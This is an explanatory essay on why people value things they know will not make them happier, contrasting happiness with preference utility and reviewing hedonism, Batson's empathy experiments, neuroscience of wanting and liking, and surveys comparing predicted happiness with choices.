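# Utility functions and happiness: why people value things they know will not make them happier

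## What does the objection say, and which meaning of "utility" does it attack?

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that a person ranks higher. Economists and decision theorists use utility functions to describe what people want and to work out what they should choose when the results are uncertain, and designers of artificial agents use them to specify goals. But "utility" is also an old word for pleasure or happiness, and this double meaning has led to a common objection. People care about many things that they know will not make them happier, such as the welfare of strangers or the truth of a comforting belief, so critics conclude that no utility function can describe what people value.

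A thought experiment from 2009 illustrates the objection. A company offers to double a person's happiness for the rest of her life. If she accepts, five strangers in a distant country will die, and the company will then erase her memory of the deal. Many people would presumably refuse, though this is a guess rather than a survey result. The objection requires only that some people would refuse while thinking clearly.

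The refuser's own feelings do not easily explain her choice. Her distress between agreeing and forgetting would have to outweigh a lifetime of doubled happiness. Even if her memory were not erased, the deaths might hardly affect her, since strangers die in distant countries every minute and few people feel it. Her choice may also depend on facts that do not affect her feelings. She might accept if the five were serial killers or sincerely wished to die, although she would still end up with the same happiness and no memory of the deal. In a milder case, newspaper readers do not feel ten times worse about a fire that kills a thousand factory workers than about one that kills a hundred, yet they would judge it to be roughly ten times as bad.

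As an argument the objection runs like this:

1. If a utility function describes what a person values, its numbers measure how happy each outcome makes that person.
2. People prefer some outcomes while knowing that these will make them no happier, or less happy, than the alternatives.
3. Such preferences need not involve any confusion or irrationality.
4. So no utility function describes what people value.

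The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 2 is a claim about human psychology that evidence can test. Premise 1 is a claim about what "utility" means, which is a problem because the word has at least three meanings.

### Happiness, choice and a person's good

In 1789 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, in *The Principle of Utility*, defined utility as the tendency of a thing to produce pleasure or happiness, or to prevent pain. He added that benefit, advantage, pleasure, good and happiness all meant the same thing in this context. To assess an action, he started with one person it affects and valued each pleasure and pain by its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. He also counted the later pleasures and pains that the first ones cause. He then compared the total pleasure with the total pain, and repeated this for everyone else affected.

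A follower of Bentham would also condemn the deal, because the final sum covers everyone and five people lose all their future happiness so that one can have more. The objection therefore concerns the chooser's happiness, not happiness in general.

Two centuries later, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, gave separate names to two meanings of "utility". "Experienced utility" is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience. "Decision utility" is the weight an outcome has in a person's decisions, which economists infer from choices and then use to explain choices. They give the example of a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one that works normally and one that shocks him whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. They have the same decision utility for him, even though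 the faulty one gives him lower experienced utility.

The remaining meaning of "utility" is what is good for a person. In *Lessons from economics*, the philosopher Broome points out that economists often judge policies by adding up people's "utilities", meaning their well-being. Elsewhere the same economists define utility as the value of a function that represents a person's preferences, so that one thing has more utility than another if and only if she prefers it. That definition doesn't imply that the thing is good for her. Broome thinks using the word both ways has encouraged economists to assume that whatever a person prefers is better for her, and he would rather they stopped using "utility" to mean a person's good.

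It helps to divide the ground more finely. Imagine four functions, each of which takes a complete history of the world and returns a number for one person:

- how the history affects her states of mind;
- how she values it for her own sake;
- how she values it from an impartial, moral point of view;
- how it ranks in the choices she would actually make, including choices between gambles.

The deal ranks differently under each of these meanings. If utility measures states of mind, accepting is clearly better. From the moral point of view, most people would say that refusing is better. For her own sake, the answer could go either way, since someone who minds being deceived about her own past may count the erased memory as a loss to herself, even though she will never notice it. If utility describes actual choices, the ranking depends on what she does. A person who gave in to temptation would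 rank accepting above refusing in her choices but below it in her moral judgement.

### How economics changed the meaning

Nineteenth-century economists still understood utility as pleasure and pain. In 1881, Francis Edgeworth imagined a perfect instrument that would continuously record a person's pleasure as a curve. The area under the curve between two dates would be the quantity of happiness in that period. No such instrument existed, and economists gradually came to infer utility from choices instead. Kahneman and colleagues report two standard justifications for the change. One is that nobody can observe or measure how an experience feels. The other is that measurement is unnecessary, because rational people who want the most pleasant experience possible will choose accordingly, so their choices contain all the information required.

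The second justification applies only to people who *want* the most pleasant experience. The woman who turns down the deal has other aims, so her choice doesn't show what would feel best to her. Kahneman and colleagues reject both justifications for a different reason. They hold that researchers can measure experience, and that even people who want pleasant experiences often choose badly. They explicitly decline to endorse the view that pleasure and pain govern human action, and they apply their measure only where a separate value judgement has established that experience is what matters.

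The modern meaning got its mathematical form in 1944, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person whose preferences satisfy certain conditions behaves as if she were maximising the average value of some function, which they called utility. Broome stresses that nothing in their work implies that this function measures well-being. They did not make this clear themselves, but the economist Kenneth Arrow did in 1951, when he noted that one could just as well use the square of their scale and say that people maximise the average value of its square root. The scale is chosen for convenience in describing behaviour under risk, and Arrow saw no special ethical significance in it.

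### Two formulas and two tests

Write *o* for an outcome, meaning a complete way things might turn out, including facts that the person never learns. Write *P(o|a)* for the probability she gives to that outcome if she takes action *a*. Let *h(o)* be her happiness in the outcome, that is, how good her experience feels to her. The expected hedonic reward of the action, or expected happiness for short, is then

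Expected happiness of *a* = Σ *P(o|a)* × *h(o)*

where the sum runs over all outcomes. Now let *U(o)* be her preference utility, a number assigned so that her preferences, including those between gambles, follow its expected value:

Expected utility of *a* = Σ *P(o|a)* × *U(o)*

The formulas are easy to confuse because they differ in a single letter, but *h* measures how she feels and *U* represents what she prefers. In the deal, *h* might be 50 if she refuses and 100 if she accepts. If she prefers to refuse, *U* must be higher for refusing, say 10 against 2, which is consistent with *h* being higher for accepting.

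Failing to maximise expected happiness does not show that a person values something besides her own happiness. She may care only about happiness but dislike taking risks with it. Suppose she can have 1 unit of happiness for certain, or a coin toss between 2 units and none. Expected happiness is 1 either way. If her preference utility is the square root of her happiness, the certain unit has an expected utility of 1 and the coin toss only about 0.71, so she takes the certain unit. Broome uses a gamble of this kind to argue that a risk to a person's good may itself be bad for her, and that utility therefore need not be linear in her good. Similarly, her preference utility *U* can be a nonlinear function of her happiness *h* and still depend on nothing else.

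A preference for less happiness shows something stronger, that *U* does not always rise with *h*. Suppose she prefers outcome A to outcome B, although A contains less happiness for her. Since *U* follows her preferences, *U*(A) is greater than *U*(B). If *U* always rose with *h*, *U*(A) would be smaller. Anyone who refuses the deal has a preference of this kind.

Her utility might still be a function of her happiness, though an odd one. An ascetic, for example, might hold that moderate contentment is best and that anything more is corrupting. His *U* would rise with *h* to a peak and then fall. He too would turn down a doubling of his happiness, but his reason would have nothing to do with the five strangers.

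To rule him out, take away the bribe. Compare two outcomes in which a person's life feels exactly the same from beginning to end. In one of them five strangers die and she never hears of it; in the other they live. Suppose she strictly prefers that they live. If *U* were any function *f* of happiness, whatever its shape, then equal happiness would give equal utility:

*h*(A) = *h*(B), so *f*(*h*(A)) = *f*(*h*(B)), so *U*(A) = *U*(B)

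But she strictly prefers A to B, so *U*(A) is greater than *U*(B). No such *f* exists, so *U* is not a function of *h*. Because the two lives match in everything she feels, and not only in total pleasure, *U* cannot be a function of any other feature of her experience either, such as how meaningful her life seems to her. This result is much stronger than what the refusal of the deal shows, and it needs only one such preference. Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies any experience one likes, is the best-known attempt to find one.

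Philosophers argue about value in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* describes a class of objections built on pairs of cases with equal pleasure but unequal value. W. D. Ross, for example, compared a world where the virtuous have the pleasure and the vicious the pain with a world where the reverse is true. The totals are the same, but Ross judged the first world better. He was judging which world is better, however, whereas the test above concerns what somebody prefers. A person could accept his judgement and still not care which world came about.

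### Why the person has to know

People often end up less happy than they might have been because they guessed wrong about how something would feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who steps into a shower expecting it to be pleasantly warm and is scalded, which she did not value. Kahneman and colleagues describe two experiments in which people had the same food or heard the same music repeatedly for a week, and could not predict how their liking for it would change.

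In the formulas, an outcome is a complete way things might turn out, so it already includes how the shower feels. The bather's mistake was in *P(o|a)*, because she gave too much probability to the outcomes with warm water. If she corrected that probability, she would choose differently without changing what she values. The woman who refuses the deal has no such mistake to correct. She knows that accepting would make her happier, and her reason for refusing is in *U*.

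Memory can mislead people in the same way. In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues report, 32 participants held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the experimenter let the temperature rise by one degree, which was still uncomfortable. The longer trial contained all the discomfort of the shorter one and some more, yet 69 per cent chose to repeat it. In interviews, participants gave no sign of wanting extra pain. They chose the trial they remembered disliking less, and the milder ending had improved their memory of the whole longer trial. When people compare descriptions of the two trials side by side, they almost always pick the shorter one.

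Results like these count against the idea that choices reveal what feels best. But they don't support premise 2, because the participants did not think they were giving up comfort for something else.

Even when someone knows that a choice will make him less happy, the choice may not show what he values. He may stay up watching television, for example, knowing that he will be miserable in the morning and wishing that he would stop. The objection is stronger if it relies on preferences a person would stand by on reflection, and refusing to trade five lives for one's own pleasure is a good candidate.

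### Two kinds of hedonism

Bentham opened his book by claiming that pain and pleasure are "two sovereign masters" that determine what people do and also show them what they ought to do. This claim combines a theory of motivation with a theory of value, and the objection affects the two very differently.

Psychological hedonism is a theory of motivation. It holds that people ultimately desire only their own pleasure and the avoidance of pain, so a single person who ultimately wants something else would refute it. Hedonism about well-being is a claim about value, one of several that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups under ethical hedonism. It holds that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it, whatever that person desires.

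Psychological hedonism can be true without hedonism about well-being, and vice versa. If a soldier chooses a painful death to save her comrades, and does it for their sake, psychological hedonism is false. Hedonism about well-being could still be true, and its defenders can even say that it explains why people call her act a sacrifice, since she gave up what was good for her. Conversely, everybody might pursue only pleasure even though friendship or knowledge also made their lives better, apart from any pleasure they brought. In that case, psychological hedonism would be true and hedonism about well-being would be false.

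So a person who refuses the deal is no problem for hedonists about well-being. They can say that she has made herself worse off, and perhaps admire her for it. But the psychological hedonist has to find some pleasure she was seeking or some pain she was avoiding. He might start with the moment of decision, since the company erases the memory only after she has agreed. Saying yes to five deaths may feel so dreadful that she refuses just to make the feeling stop.

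## Could people still be choosing everything for the sake of happiness?

A psychological hedonist can appeal to other feelings besides the dread of saying yes to the company. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* retells a story in which Abraham Lincoln, while arguing that everyone acts from self-interest, stops to save some piglets from drowning. His companion says he has just refuted himself. Lincoln replies that he did it for his own peace of mind, because he would have had none all day if he had left the old sow worrying about them.

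Many kind acts fit this pattern. Someone who gives to strangers may enjoy having done right, or may be escaping guilt. A father who saves for his children's future may enjoy picturing it. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) considers how the explanation might extend even to people who die for others. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade may be escaping the guilt and shame he expects to feel if his comrades die. He may be hoping for a reward in an afterlife, or he may not have realised that the grenade would kill him. He might sincerely deny all this and be wrong, since people often cannot observe their own motives. The theory is also simple, because it explains everything people do by a single motive, but simplicity counts for little unless the theory explains the facts as well as its rivals do.

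Psychological hedonists accept that people want others to be happy, but hold that such desires are instrumental, meaning that people want the other person's happiness as a means to their own. An ultimate desire is a desire for something as an end in itself. Hedonists would be wrong if anyone had even one ultimate desire for something other than their own happiness, whether or not that desire was kind. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a madman whose ultimate desire is that chimpanzees hold a tea party in the cathedral. If the madman arranges this in his will, he cannot be doing it to enjoy the party, although a hedonist could say that he enjoys looking forward to it.

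### What would count against it

Replies like that one led the philosopher Joel Feinberg to suspect that defenders of universal self-interest would accept no behaviour as evidence against their view. The complaint is fair against anyone who thinks up a new pleasure to explain each case. But researchers can test the claim that people choose everything for the sake of happiness, because a person who wants something only as a means should lose interest in it once she can get the end another way.

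Batson and Shaw illustrate the method with two colleagues. One morning Suzie, who loves music, is unusually attentive to Frank, who has money. She may have come to like him, or she may want him to take her to a concert. Then her father sends her two tickets. If she walks past Frank to invite John, Frank can infer that she was attentive because she wanted to go to the concert.

Each version of hedonism can be tested this way. If a woman helps strangers for the glow of having done right, she should want to be the one who helps, and be disappointed when somebody else gets there first. If she helps to escape guilt or distress, she should be just as content to leave, or to accept a good excuse, as long as the feeling stops. If she wants the pleasant thought that the strangers are safe, a convincing lie should satisfy her as much as the truth. The same tests work for unconscious motives, because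 they depend on what people do rather than what they report, but the hedonist has to specify beforehand which feeling is the motive.

### Pleasure as a by-product

Joseph Butler, an English bishop, gave the most famous argument against psychological hedonism in 1726. He argued that eating food is more enjoyable than swallowing a stone because people have an appetite for food and none for stones. The pleasure depends on an earlier desire for the thing itself. In the same way, second place delights a runner who hoped to finish in the top three but disappoints one who cared only about winning. News that five strangers have survived will please only someone who already wanted them to survive.

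Many philosophers thought this settled the matter, but Elliott Sober, a philosopher, and David Sloan Wilson, a biologist, found a gap in it. Butler has shown that the eater desires food. He has not shown that this desire is ultimate, and a hedonist can put another desire behind it:

desire for pleasure → desire for food → eating → pleasure

Everything Butler noticed about food and stones fits this chain. To rule it out, he would have to assume that people desire food for its own sake, which is the point in dispute.

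His argument still refutes the common inference that if helping felt good, the helper must have done it in order to feel good. Batson and Shaw point out that this inference confuses the claim that people always feel pleasure when they get what they want with the claim that what they want is always pleasure. Lincoln's peace of mind is evidence for the first claim, which could be true even if he cared about the piglets for their own sake.

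The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related point in his 2007 essay *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, on the website Read the Sequences. If he takes an ibuprofen for a headache while writing, he values the reduction in pain, but it need not be the only consequence he cares about or the most important one. He argues that reducing all value to happiness requires showing that happiness is the *only* consequence that matters. Showing that it plays a part in most decisions, or even that it matters most in every decision, is not enough. He credits the point to a paper by Sober and Wilson.

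Yudkowsky's own test case came from a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock, who had predicted that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky said he would not take them. Stock answered that the pills would be far more fun than doing the science. Yudkowsky agreed this was possible and said he would therefore make sure never to take them.

This is only one man's report of what he would do, but it shows how happiness can be involved in everything a person values without being all that he values. Yudkowsky does not think that discoveries matter apart from people. He says he would see no value in a screensaver that made beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody ever saw them. For full value he wants a real discovery and somebody who takes joy in it. A crude way to write this is

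*U* = *d* × *j*

where *d* is 1 if the discovery is real and 0 if it is not, and *j* is the amount of joy. With no joy, *U* is zero, so joy is necessary for anything in this example to have value. Yet a pill that gives 10 units of joy and no discovery scores 0, while a real discovery that gives 6 units scores 6. Someone who watched this person only in ordinary life, where the joy of discovery comes from discoveries, could easily conclude that he was after the joy.

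### The mother and the type error

In another essay, *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who claims that people care only about their own states of mind. The philosopher says that a mother who helps her son really wants to *believe* that he is doing well, because the belief makes her happy. Someone objects that a mother might die pushing her son out of the path of a truck, and then she won't be happy. The philosopher replies that she still valued that choice above the others, because of the feeling of importance she attached to it.

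Yudkowsky answers, in a mock error message from a programming language, that the philosopher has tried to convert an expected utility, which applies to actions, into a utility, which applies to outcomes.

The philosopher first claimed that *U(o)* depends only on the mother's state of mind in the outcome. If that were true, she would be indifferent between any two futures in which she felt the same. After the objection, he switched to expected utility and said that pushing her son had the highest value for her as an action. But the chosen action has the highest expected utility for *anyone* who maximizes expected utility, so we can't learn from his reply whether she cares about her son, her own pleasure or something else.

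A more careful hedonist can avoid the error made by the philosopher in the story. He can say that the mother foresees years of grief and guilt if she stands still, and a last second of relief if she pushes her son clear. These are experiences, so they belong to the outcomes and count towards her happiness *h(o)*. Suppose the last second is worth 1 unit of happiness to her and death adds nothing further. If she expects the rest of her life without her son to come to −10, then pushing him clear maximises her expected happiness. This argument has no type error, and "just dead" is no longer an objection to it, because being dead may be better than being miserable.

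But this hedonist is making a risky claim: that the mother expects the rest of her life to be worse for her than death, not just very sad. If she thought she would recover and come out at +20, hedonism implies that she would let the truck hit her son. The explanation also fails if she would still push him out of the way after someone offered her a pill that would remove all her grief and guilt. It is hard to imagine a mother stepping back on hearing about the pill, though that is an intuition, not an experimental result.

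A hedonist might instead point to what the mother feels when she chooses. The thought of her son alive attracts her, the thought of him dead is unbearable, and the difference between these feelings causes her to act. Yudkowsky can accept this, because he agrees that the physical cause of an action is something in the mind. She has to imagine her son saved in order to save him, but her goal is to save him. If her goal were to imagine him safe, *U* would have to give high scores to futures in which she pictures him safe, and picturing him safe would be enough. Psychological hedonism is a claim about what people act for, and even if the feeling may well explain how she comes to act, it doesn't follow that she acts for the sake of the feeling.

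### Batson's experiments

From 1981, the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues applied the Suzie-and-Frank method to people who had a chance to help a stranger. They wanted to know why people who feel empathy for someone in trouble are more likely to help. Batson thought that empathy creates an ultimate desire for the other person's welfare. The main hedonist alternative was that people help in order to stop the unpleasant feeling of watching someone suffer.

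The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes the first of these experiments. Students watched what they thought was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals while she worked on a task. She was actually an actor on a recording. After two trials, Elaine explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked the student whether they would take her place. Some students could leave at once if they declined, while others would have to watch eight more trials. To vary empathy, Batson's team showed each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, which made her values and interests look either very similar to the student's or very different.

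If people help only to end their own discomfort, they should rarely volunteer when they can simply walk out. *The Development of Altruism with Special Reference to Human Relationships* gives the proportions who agreed to take the shocks:

| | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different from the student | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar to the student | 91% | 82% |

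Most students who thought they had little in common with Elaine left when they could, as a hedonist would expect. Students who thought she was like them stayed and took the shocks, even though they could have left without penalty.

In a later version of the experiment, Batson's team told participants that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", and even those who felt empathy tended to leave when leaving was easy. Their concern could still have been genuine, since a person can care about Elaine for her own sake but care more about avoiding pain.

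A hedonist could reply that a student who walks away from the screen may keep thinking about Elaine. If people who feel empathy expect the memory to trouble them, taking her place may be the only way to get rid of the distress, so the hedonist would expect them to help even when they are free to leave. In 2009 Stocks and colleagues tested this by varying how easily participants thought they could forget the victim. Empathy was still associated with helping when participants expected to forget relatively easily. Forgetting plays the same role here as in the deal with the company.

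Another possibility is that people help because they fear what others will think of them. In a 1986 experiment, participants read notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student, and then had the chance to spend time with her. Some believed that nobody, including Janet, would ever know if they declined. Participants asked to imagine her feelings offered more time than those asked to read objectively, whether or not anyone would know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this secrecy would not extend to God. Participants who believed in divine punishment could still have been acting to avoid it, and Batson's experiments do not rule that out.

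The psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues objected in 1997 that empathy may blur the boundary between oneself and the other person, so that helping Elaine is a way of helping oneself. Their participants represented the relationship by choosing among pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees, and rated how far they would call themselves and the other person "we". But someone can choose heavily overlapping circles without believing that she and Elaine are literally one person, and her help would count as self-interest only if she believed something like that.

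The link between empathy and helping has mostly held up. McAuliffe and colleagues confirmed it in 2018 in a preregistered study of 680 online participants. Results conflict in dictator games, where one player decides how to split a sum of money with another. In *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions* (2016), players gave over 70 per cent of their money to people they saw suffering, whereas *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity* (2019) found that inducing empathy did not affect how much people gave. None of these three studies establishes why empathetic people help when they do.

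The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Batson has not yet proved that altruism exists, partly because his participants may have been following a social norm or a moral principle. That doubt matters less to the objection to utility functions than it may seem. An ultimate desire to keep a promise or obey a norm isn't altruistic, but it isn't a desire for pleasure either, so it would refute psychological hedonism just as well. But if a student helps automatically, out of habit, her behaviour isn't aimed at pleasure, yet it may not reveal anything she values.

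### Would evolution have produced hedonists?

Having rejected Butler's argument, Sober and Wilson offered one from evolutionary biology in *Unto Others* (1998). They asked what kind of mind natural selection would probably have given to animals whose young need care. A purely hedonistic parent looks after her child by a roundabout route:

desire for pleasure → belief that helping the child will bring the most pleasure → desire to help

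A parent with mixed motives has an ultimate desire to help her child as well as desires for pleasure, whereas a purely hedonistic parent helps only because she believes it will be pleasant. Sober and Wilson saw no reason to think that the genes for either design were less available, or that either used more energy. But they thought the hedonistic design less reliable, because it fails whenever the parent doubts that helping will be pleasant, and because her belief has to be true often enough to survive experience. If a mechanism has three steps that each work 95 per cent of the time, the whole works only about 86 per cent of the time. Sober and Wilson concluded that natural selection is unlikely to have made people purely egoistic.

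The argument works only if parents could easily lose the belief that helping their children feels good. Natural selection might have made parents certain of this from the start and hard to dissuade. It might also have made a child's crying so painful to hear that no parent needed to reason about it. Either design could be nearly as reliable as a direct desire to help. Selection also works only with the variations that happen to arise, and a direct desire to help may never have been among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* cite a 2007 critique by Stephen Stich and a 2011 response by Schulz. Sober and Wilson have at least shown that evolution does not support hedonism, since a mother whose genes spread because she loved her children may still love them for their own sake.

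### Wanting without liking

Neuroscience gives the hedonist less support than it once seemed to. In 1990 the philosopher Carolyn Morillo argued, mainly from work on rats, that the brain's reward centre, which drives action, is also its pleasure centre. She admitted that this was highly speculative, and research by Kent Berridge, Terry Robinson and their colleagues has since given strong reasons to doubt that the two are the same.

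Researchers distinguish "wanting", the pull that makes an animal work for something, from "liking", the pleasure the animal gets from having it. Rats cannot describe their pleasure, but they lick their lips at tastes they like and gape at tastes they dislike. These reactions change with their needs, much as human pleasure does. For example, very salty water normally makes a rat gape, but a rat short of salt licks its lips.

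*Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011) collects evidence that wanting can fall or rise without a matching change in liking. Wanting depends heavily on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, but liking does not. People with Parkinson's disease have lost many of the neurons that produce dopamine, yet they find chocolate milk as pleasant as other people do. Drugs that block dopamine reduce the wanting of cocaine and amphetamine without removing the pleasure. Mice with raised dopamine work harder for sweet food and resist distractions better, but show no more signs of enjoying the food. In people, the rise in dopamine after taking a drug correlates with how much they say they want more of it, but not with how much they say they like it.

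These findings undermine Morillo's argument, as the philosopher Timothy Schroeder concluded in 2004. The brain system that moves an animal to act can cause pleasure indirectly, but the system and the pleasure are not the same thing. The findings are weaker evidence against the claim that people always *aim* at pleasure. An addict may crave a drug he no longer enjoys because some part of him still expects to enjoy it. If he knows he won't enjoy it, his craving may be like the urge to watch late-night television against his own judgement, which is poor evidence of what he values. The woman who refuses the deal is not acting on a craving, and nobody has shown that dopamine explains her decision.

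### The cause of a desire and its object

Some philosophers give pleasure a large role in explaining desires without claiming that people desire only pleasure. *In Defense of Happiness* (Silverstein, 2000) does this in defending hedonism about well-being. Silverstein accepts that most people would refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine because they care about more than their experiences. He then asks how they came to care about those other things.

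Silverstein's answer draws on the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. When something makes people happy, they come to want it more, and after enough repetition they want it for itself. A student might take up philosophy because she enjoys it, then come to value it for its own sake, so that she would continue for a while even if she stopped enjoying it. Silverstein adds the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick's observation that people who aim only at their own pleasure tend to get less of it. Experience therefore weakens the habit of pursuing happiness directly and strengthens desires for friendship, independence and contact with reality. On this account, people refuse the experience machine because deception has nearly always hurt them, even though it would not in this case.

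The cause of a desire can differ from its object. People get thirsty because thirst kept their ancestors alive to reproduce, but a thirsty person wants water and is not trying to spread her genes. William James gave the example of a steamship, which burns coal all the way across the ocean although burning coal is not the purpose of the voyage. On Silverstein's account, past happiness is like the coal. It can explain why a woman came to care about strangers, and she can still care about them when she knows that caring will make her less happy.

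Past pleasure is probably not the source of every desire. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* reports an experiment in which rats that had never been short of salt, and so had never enjoyed a very salty taste, showed brain activity typical of wanting that taste the first time their bodies lacked salt. Children as young as 18 months will leave a new toy and cross a room to pick up a clothespin that an adult has dropped, and some evidence suggests that rewarding them makes them less inclined to help. This is weaker evidence than the rat experiment, because the children may have already learned that helping brings smiles. Silverstein says his argument requires only that happiness be a large part of the explanation for our desires.

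He also concludes, more boldly, that happiness is probably the only thing that is good for us in itself, because all our desires lead back to it. But reproduction has shaped human desires at least as deeply, and few people would infer that having descendants is the only thing that makes a life go well. Even if he is right about well-being, he has granted the premise that the objection to utility functions needs. The people he describes want some things other than happiness for their own sake, and they hold to those desires even when the machine would give them a happier life.

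## Do people choose options they expect to make them less happy?

Batson had to infer what his students wanted from whether they stayed or left. A more direct method is to ask people which of two options would make them happier and which they would choose, then see whether the answers ever differ.

The result matters to economists who want to know how much people value things like a quiet street or clean air. People rarely buy these things separately, so economists have few choices to observe and often use happiness surveys instead. If people are equally happy on a noisy street with a high income and on a quiet street with a lower one, the difference in income is an estimate of what quiet is worth to them. Using this estimate to predict what people would choose assumes that, if they knew how each option would affect their happiness, they would choose the one that would make them happier.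 If premise 2 of the objection is true, this assumption is false.

The surveys measure subjective well-being in several ways. Evaluative questions cover judgements, such as how satisfied someone is with her life as a whole. Affective questions cover feelings, such as how happy she felt yesterday. Eudaimonic questions cover whether the things she does in life seem worthwhile to her. Affective questions come closest to measuring happiness, *h(o)*. A tired parent might give a low answer to an affective question and high answers to the other two kinds.

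### Sleep or money

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a nationally representative telephone survey, and 633 students at Cornell University. They wrote 13 scenarios with two options each, and gave each group a different selection. For each scenario they were given, most respondents said which option they thought would make them happier and which they would choose.

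One scenario offers two jobs that are almost identical except for their hours and pay. The first pays $80,000 a year and allows about 7.5 hours of sleep on a work night. The second pays $140,000, but its unusual hours allow only about 6. In Denver, 12 per cent of respondents thought the first job would make them happier but said they would take the second. Only 1 per cent did the opposite. In the telephone survey the figures were 7 and 1 per cent, and among the students 23 and 1 per cent.

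The same person gave both answers at the same time, based on the same beliefs. A wrong guess about how much she would miss the sleep therefore cannot explain the mismatch.

Across the whole study, the two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time on average. Agreement varied widely between scenarios and versions of the survey, from well below 50 per cent to above 95 per cent. These are some of the results for the Cornell students, leaving out those who expected no difference in happiness:

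| First option | Second option | Chose the happier option | Happier with first, chose second | Happier with second, chose first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Orange | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| Family gathering at Thanksgiving | Saving the $500 air fare | 83% | 12% | 5% |
| Front-row concert | Friend's birthday dinner, as promised | 78% | 15% | 7% |
| Going to bed | Staying up with friends | 77% | 17% | 6% |
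| $80,000 and more sleep | $140,000 and less sleep | 75% | 23% | 1% |
| Less selective college with a lively social scene | Highly selective but isolated college | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| Interesting internship | Boring internship that helps with getting a job | 62% | 35% | 3% |

Benjamin and colleagues included the question about fruit to check their method. Little besides enjoyment depends on whether someone eats an apple or an orange, so the option people said they would choose should match the one they expected to make them happier, and it nearly always did. The two matched less often on the questions about college and internships, which the researchers had modelled on decisions that students called important in their own lives.

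In all seven scenarios where one option left people with more money, respondents favoured that option more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. One scenario offered a job paying $105,000 where colleagues at the same level averaged $120,000, or a job paying $100,000 where they averaged $85,000. Fourteen per cent of the students expected to be happier in the $100,000 job but chose the $105,000 one, while 2 per cent did the reverse.

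An agreement rate of 83 per cent does little to support psychological hedonism, because people who care about many things would also choose the happier option most of the time, as it is often better in other ways too. To find out what someone would give up happiness for, researchers have to vary the trade-off. Benjamin and colleagues did this by asking some of the Denver patients to imagine being a painter with two styles. One would bring $40,000 a year and fame after death, while the other would bring more money and no lasting impact. Each patient considered three amounts for the second style. At any one amount, an average of 12 per cent chose the style they expected to make them less happy. But 22 per cent did so for at least one of the three amounts, counting only those who favoured the second style more as its pay rose. The scenarios with a single trade-off therefore probably underestimate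 how many people would give up some happiness if the terms were right.

### What they wanted besides happiness

The Cornell students also compared the options on eleven other aspects of life, including health, romance and social life. Once predicted happiness was taken into account, the four that best explained their choices were a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness, and social status.

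Predicted happiness was still by far the best single predictor. Alone, it accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in how strongly students favoured one option over the other. The other eleven aspects together accounted for 21 per cent, and all twelve for 41 per cent. A one-point difference on the seven-point happiness scale was associated with a 0.46-point difference on the six-point choice scale, compared with 0.12 for purpose, 0.08 each for control and family happiness, and 0.06 for status. The other aspects mattered more in the internship scenario, where happiness alone accounted for 24 per cent of the variation and all twelve aspects for 37 per cent.

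These figures may exaggerate the importance of happiness. Suppose a student values honesty for its own sake and also expects to be happier in an honest workplace. Nobody asked her about honesty, so the analysis counts some of its effect on her choice as an effect of happiness. Benjamin and colleagues think the most plausible errors of this kind overstate the importance of happiness.

Some of the results fit the objection to utility functions better than others. A sense of purpose is a kind of experience, and feeling in control may be one too, so people who give up happiness for purpose may still care only about their own experiences. But a family's happiness is a fact about other people, and it helped to predict choices even after the analysis accounted for people's predictions of their own happiness. Those predictions should already have included the enjoyment of seeing their families happy,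 which a hedonist might offer as the explanation.

In a small pilot, Benjamin and colleagues asked some of the students whether they would rather have been born in 1950 or in 1990, and which they thought would make them happier. Most favoured 1990 on both questions, but more students chose 1990 while expecting to be happier with 1950 than the other way round. The pilot also included a choice between a world in which women had gained wider political and economic freedoms and one in which they had not. Significantly more students chose the freedoms while expecting to be happier without them than the other way round. These results might explain why average happiness in American surveys has stayed flat for decades although many people think life has improved.

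### Were the respondents confused?

Careless answers would also produce mismatches. But if respondents were equally careless about both questions, the mismatches would go in both directions about equally often, as they did with the fruit, rather than splitting 23 to 1, as they did with the jobs. Carelessness about only one question would pull its answers towards an even split in every scenario, but in Denver the choices were closer to an even split in some scenarios and the happiness predictions were closer in others. Benjamin and colleagues also gave the survey twice to 230 students, weeks or months apart, and used the differences between their two sets of answers to correct for random error. After this correction, purpose, control, family happiness and status still helped to explain choices.

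Another worry is that people who see two similar questions side by side may assume they should give different answers. To check this, the researchers asked some respondents only about happiness and others only about choice. The share favouring an option differed between the two questions by 7.4 percentage points on average, compared with 10.8 when the same people answered both. So seeing both questions may explain about a third of the gap.

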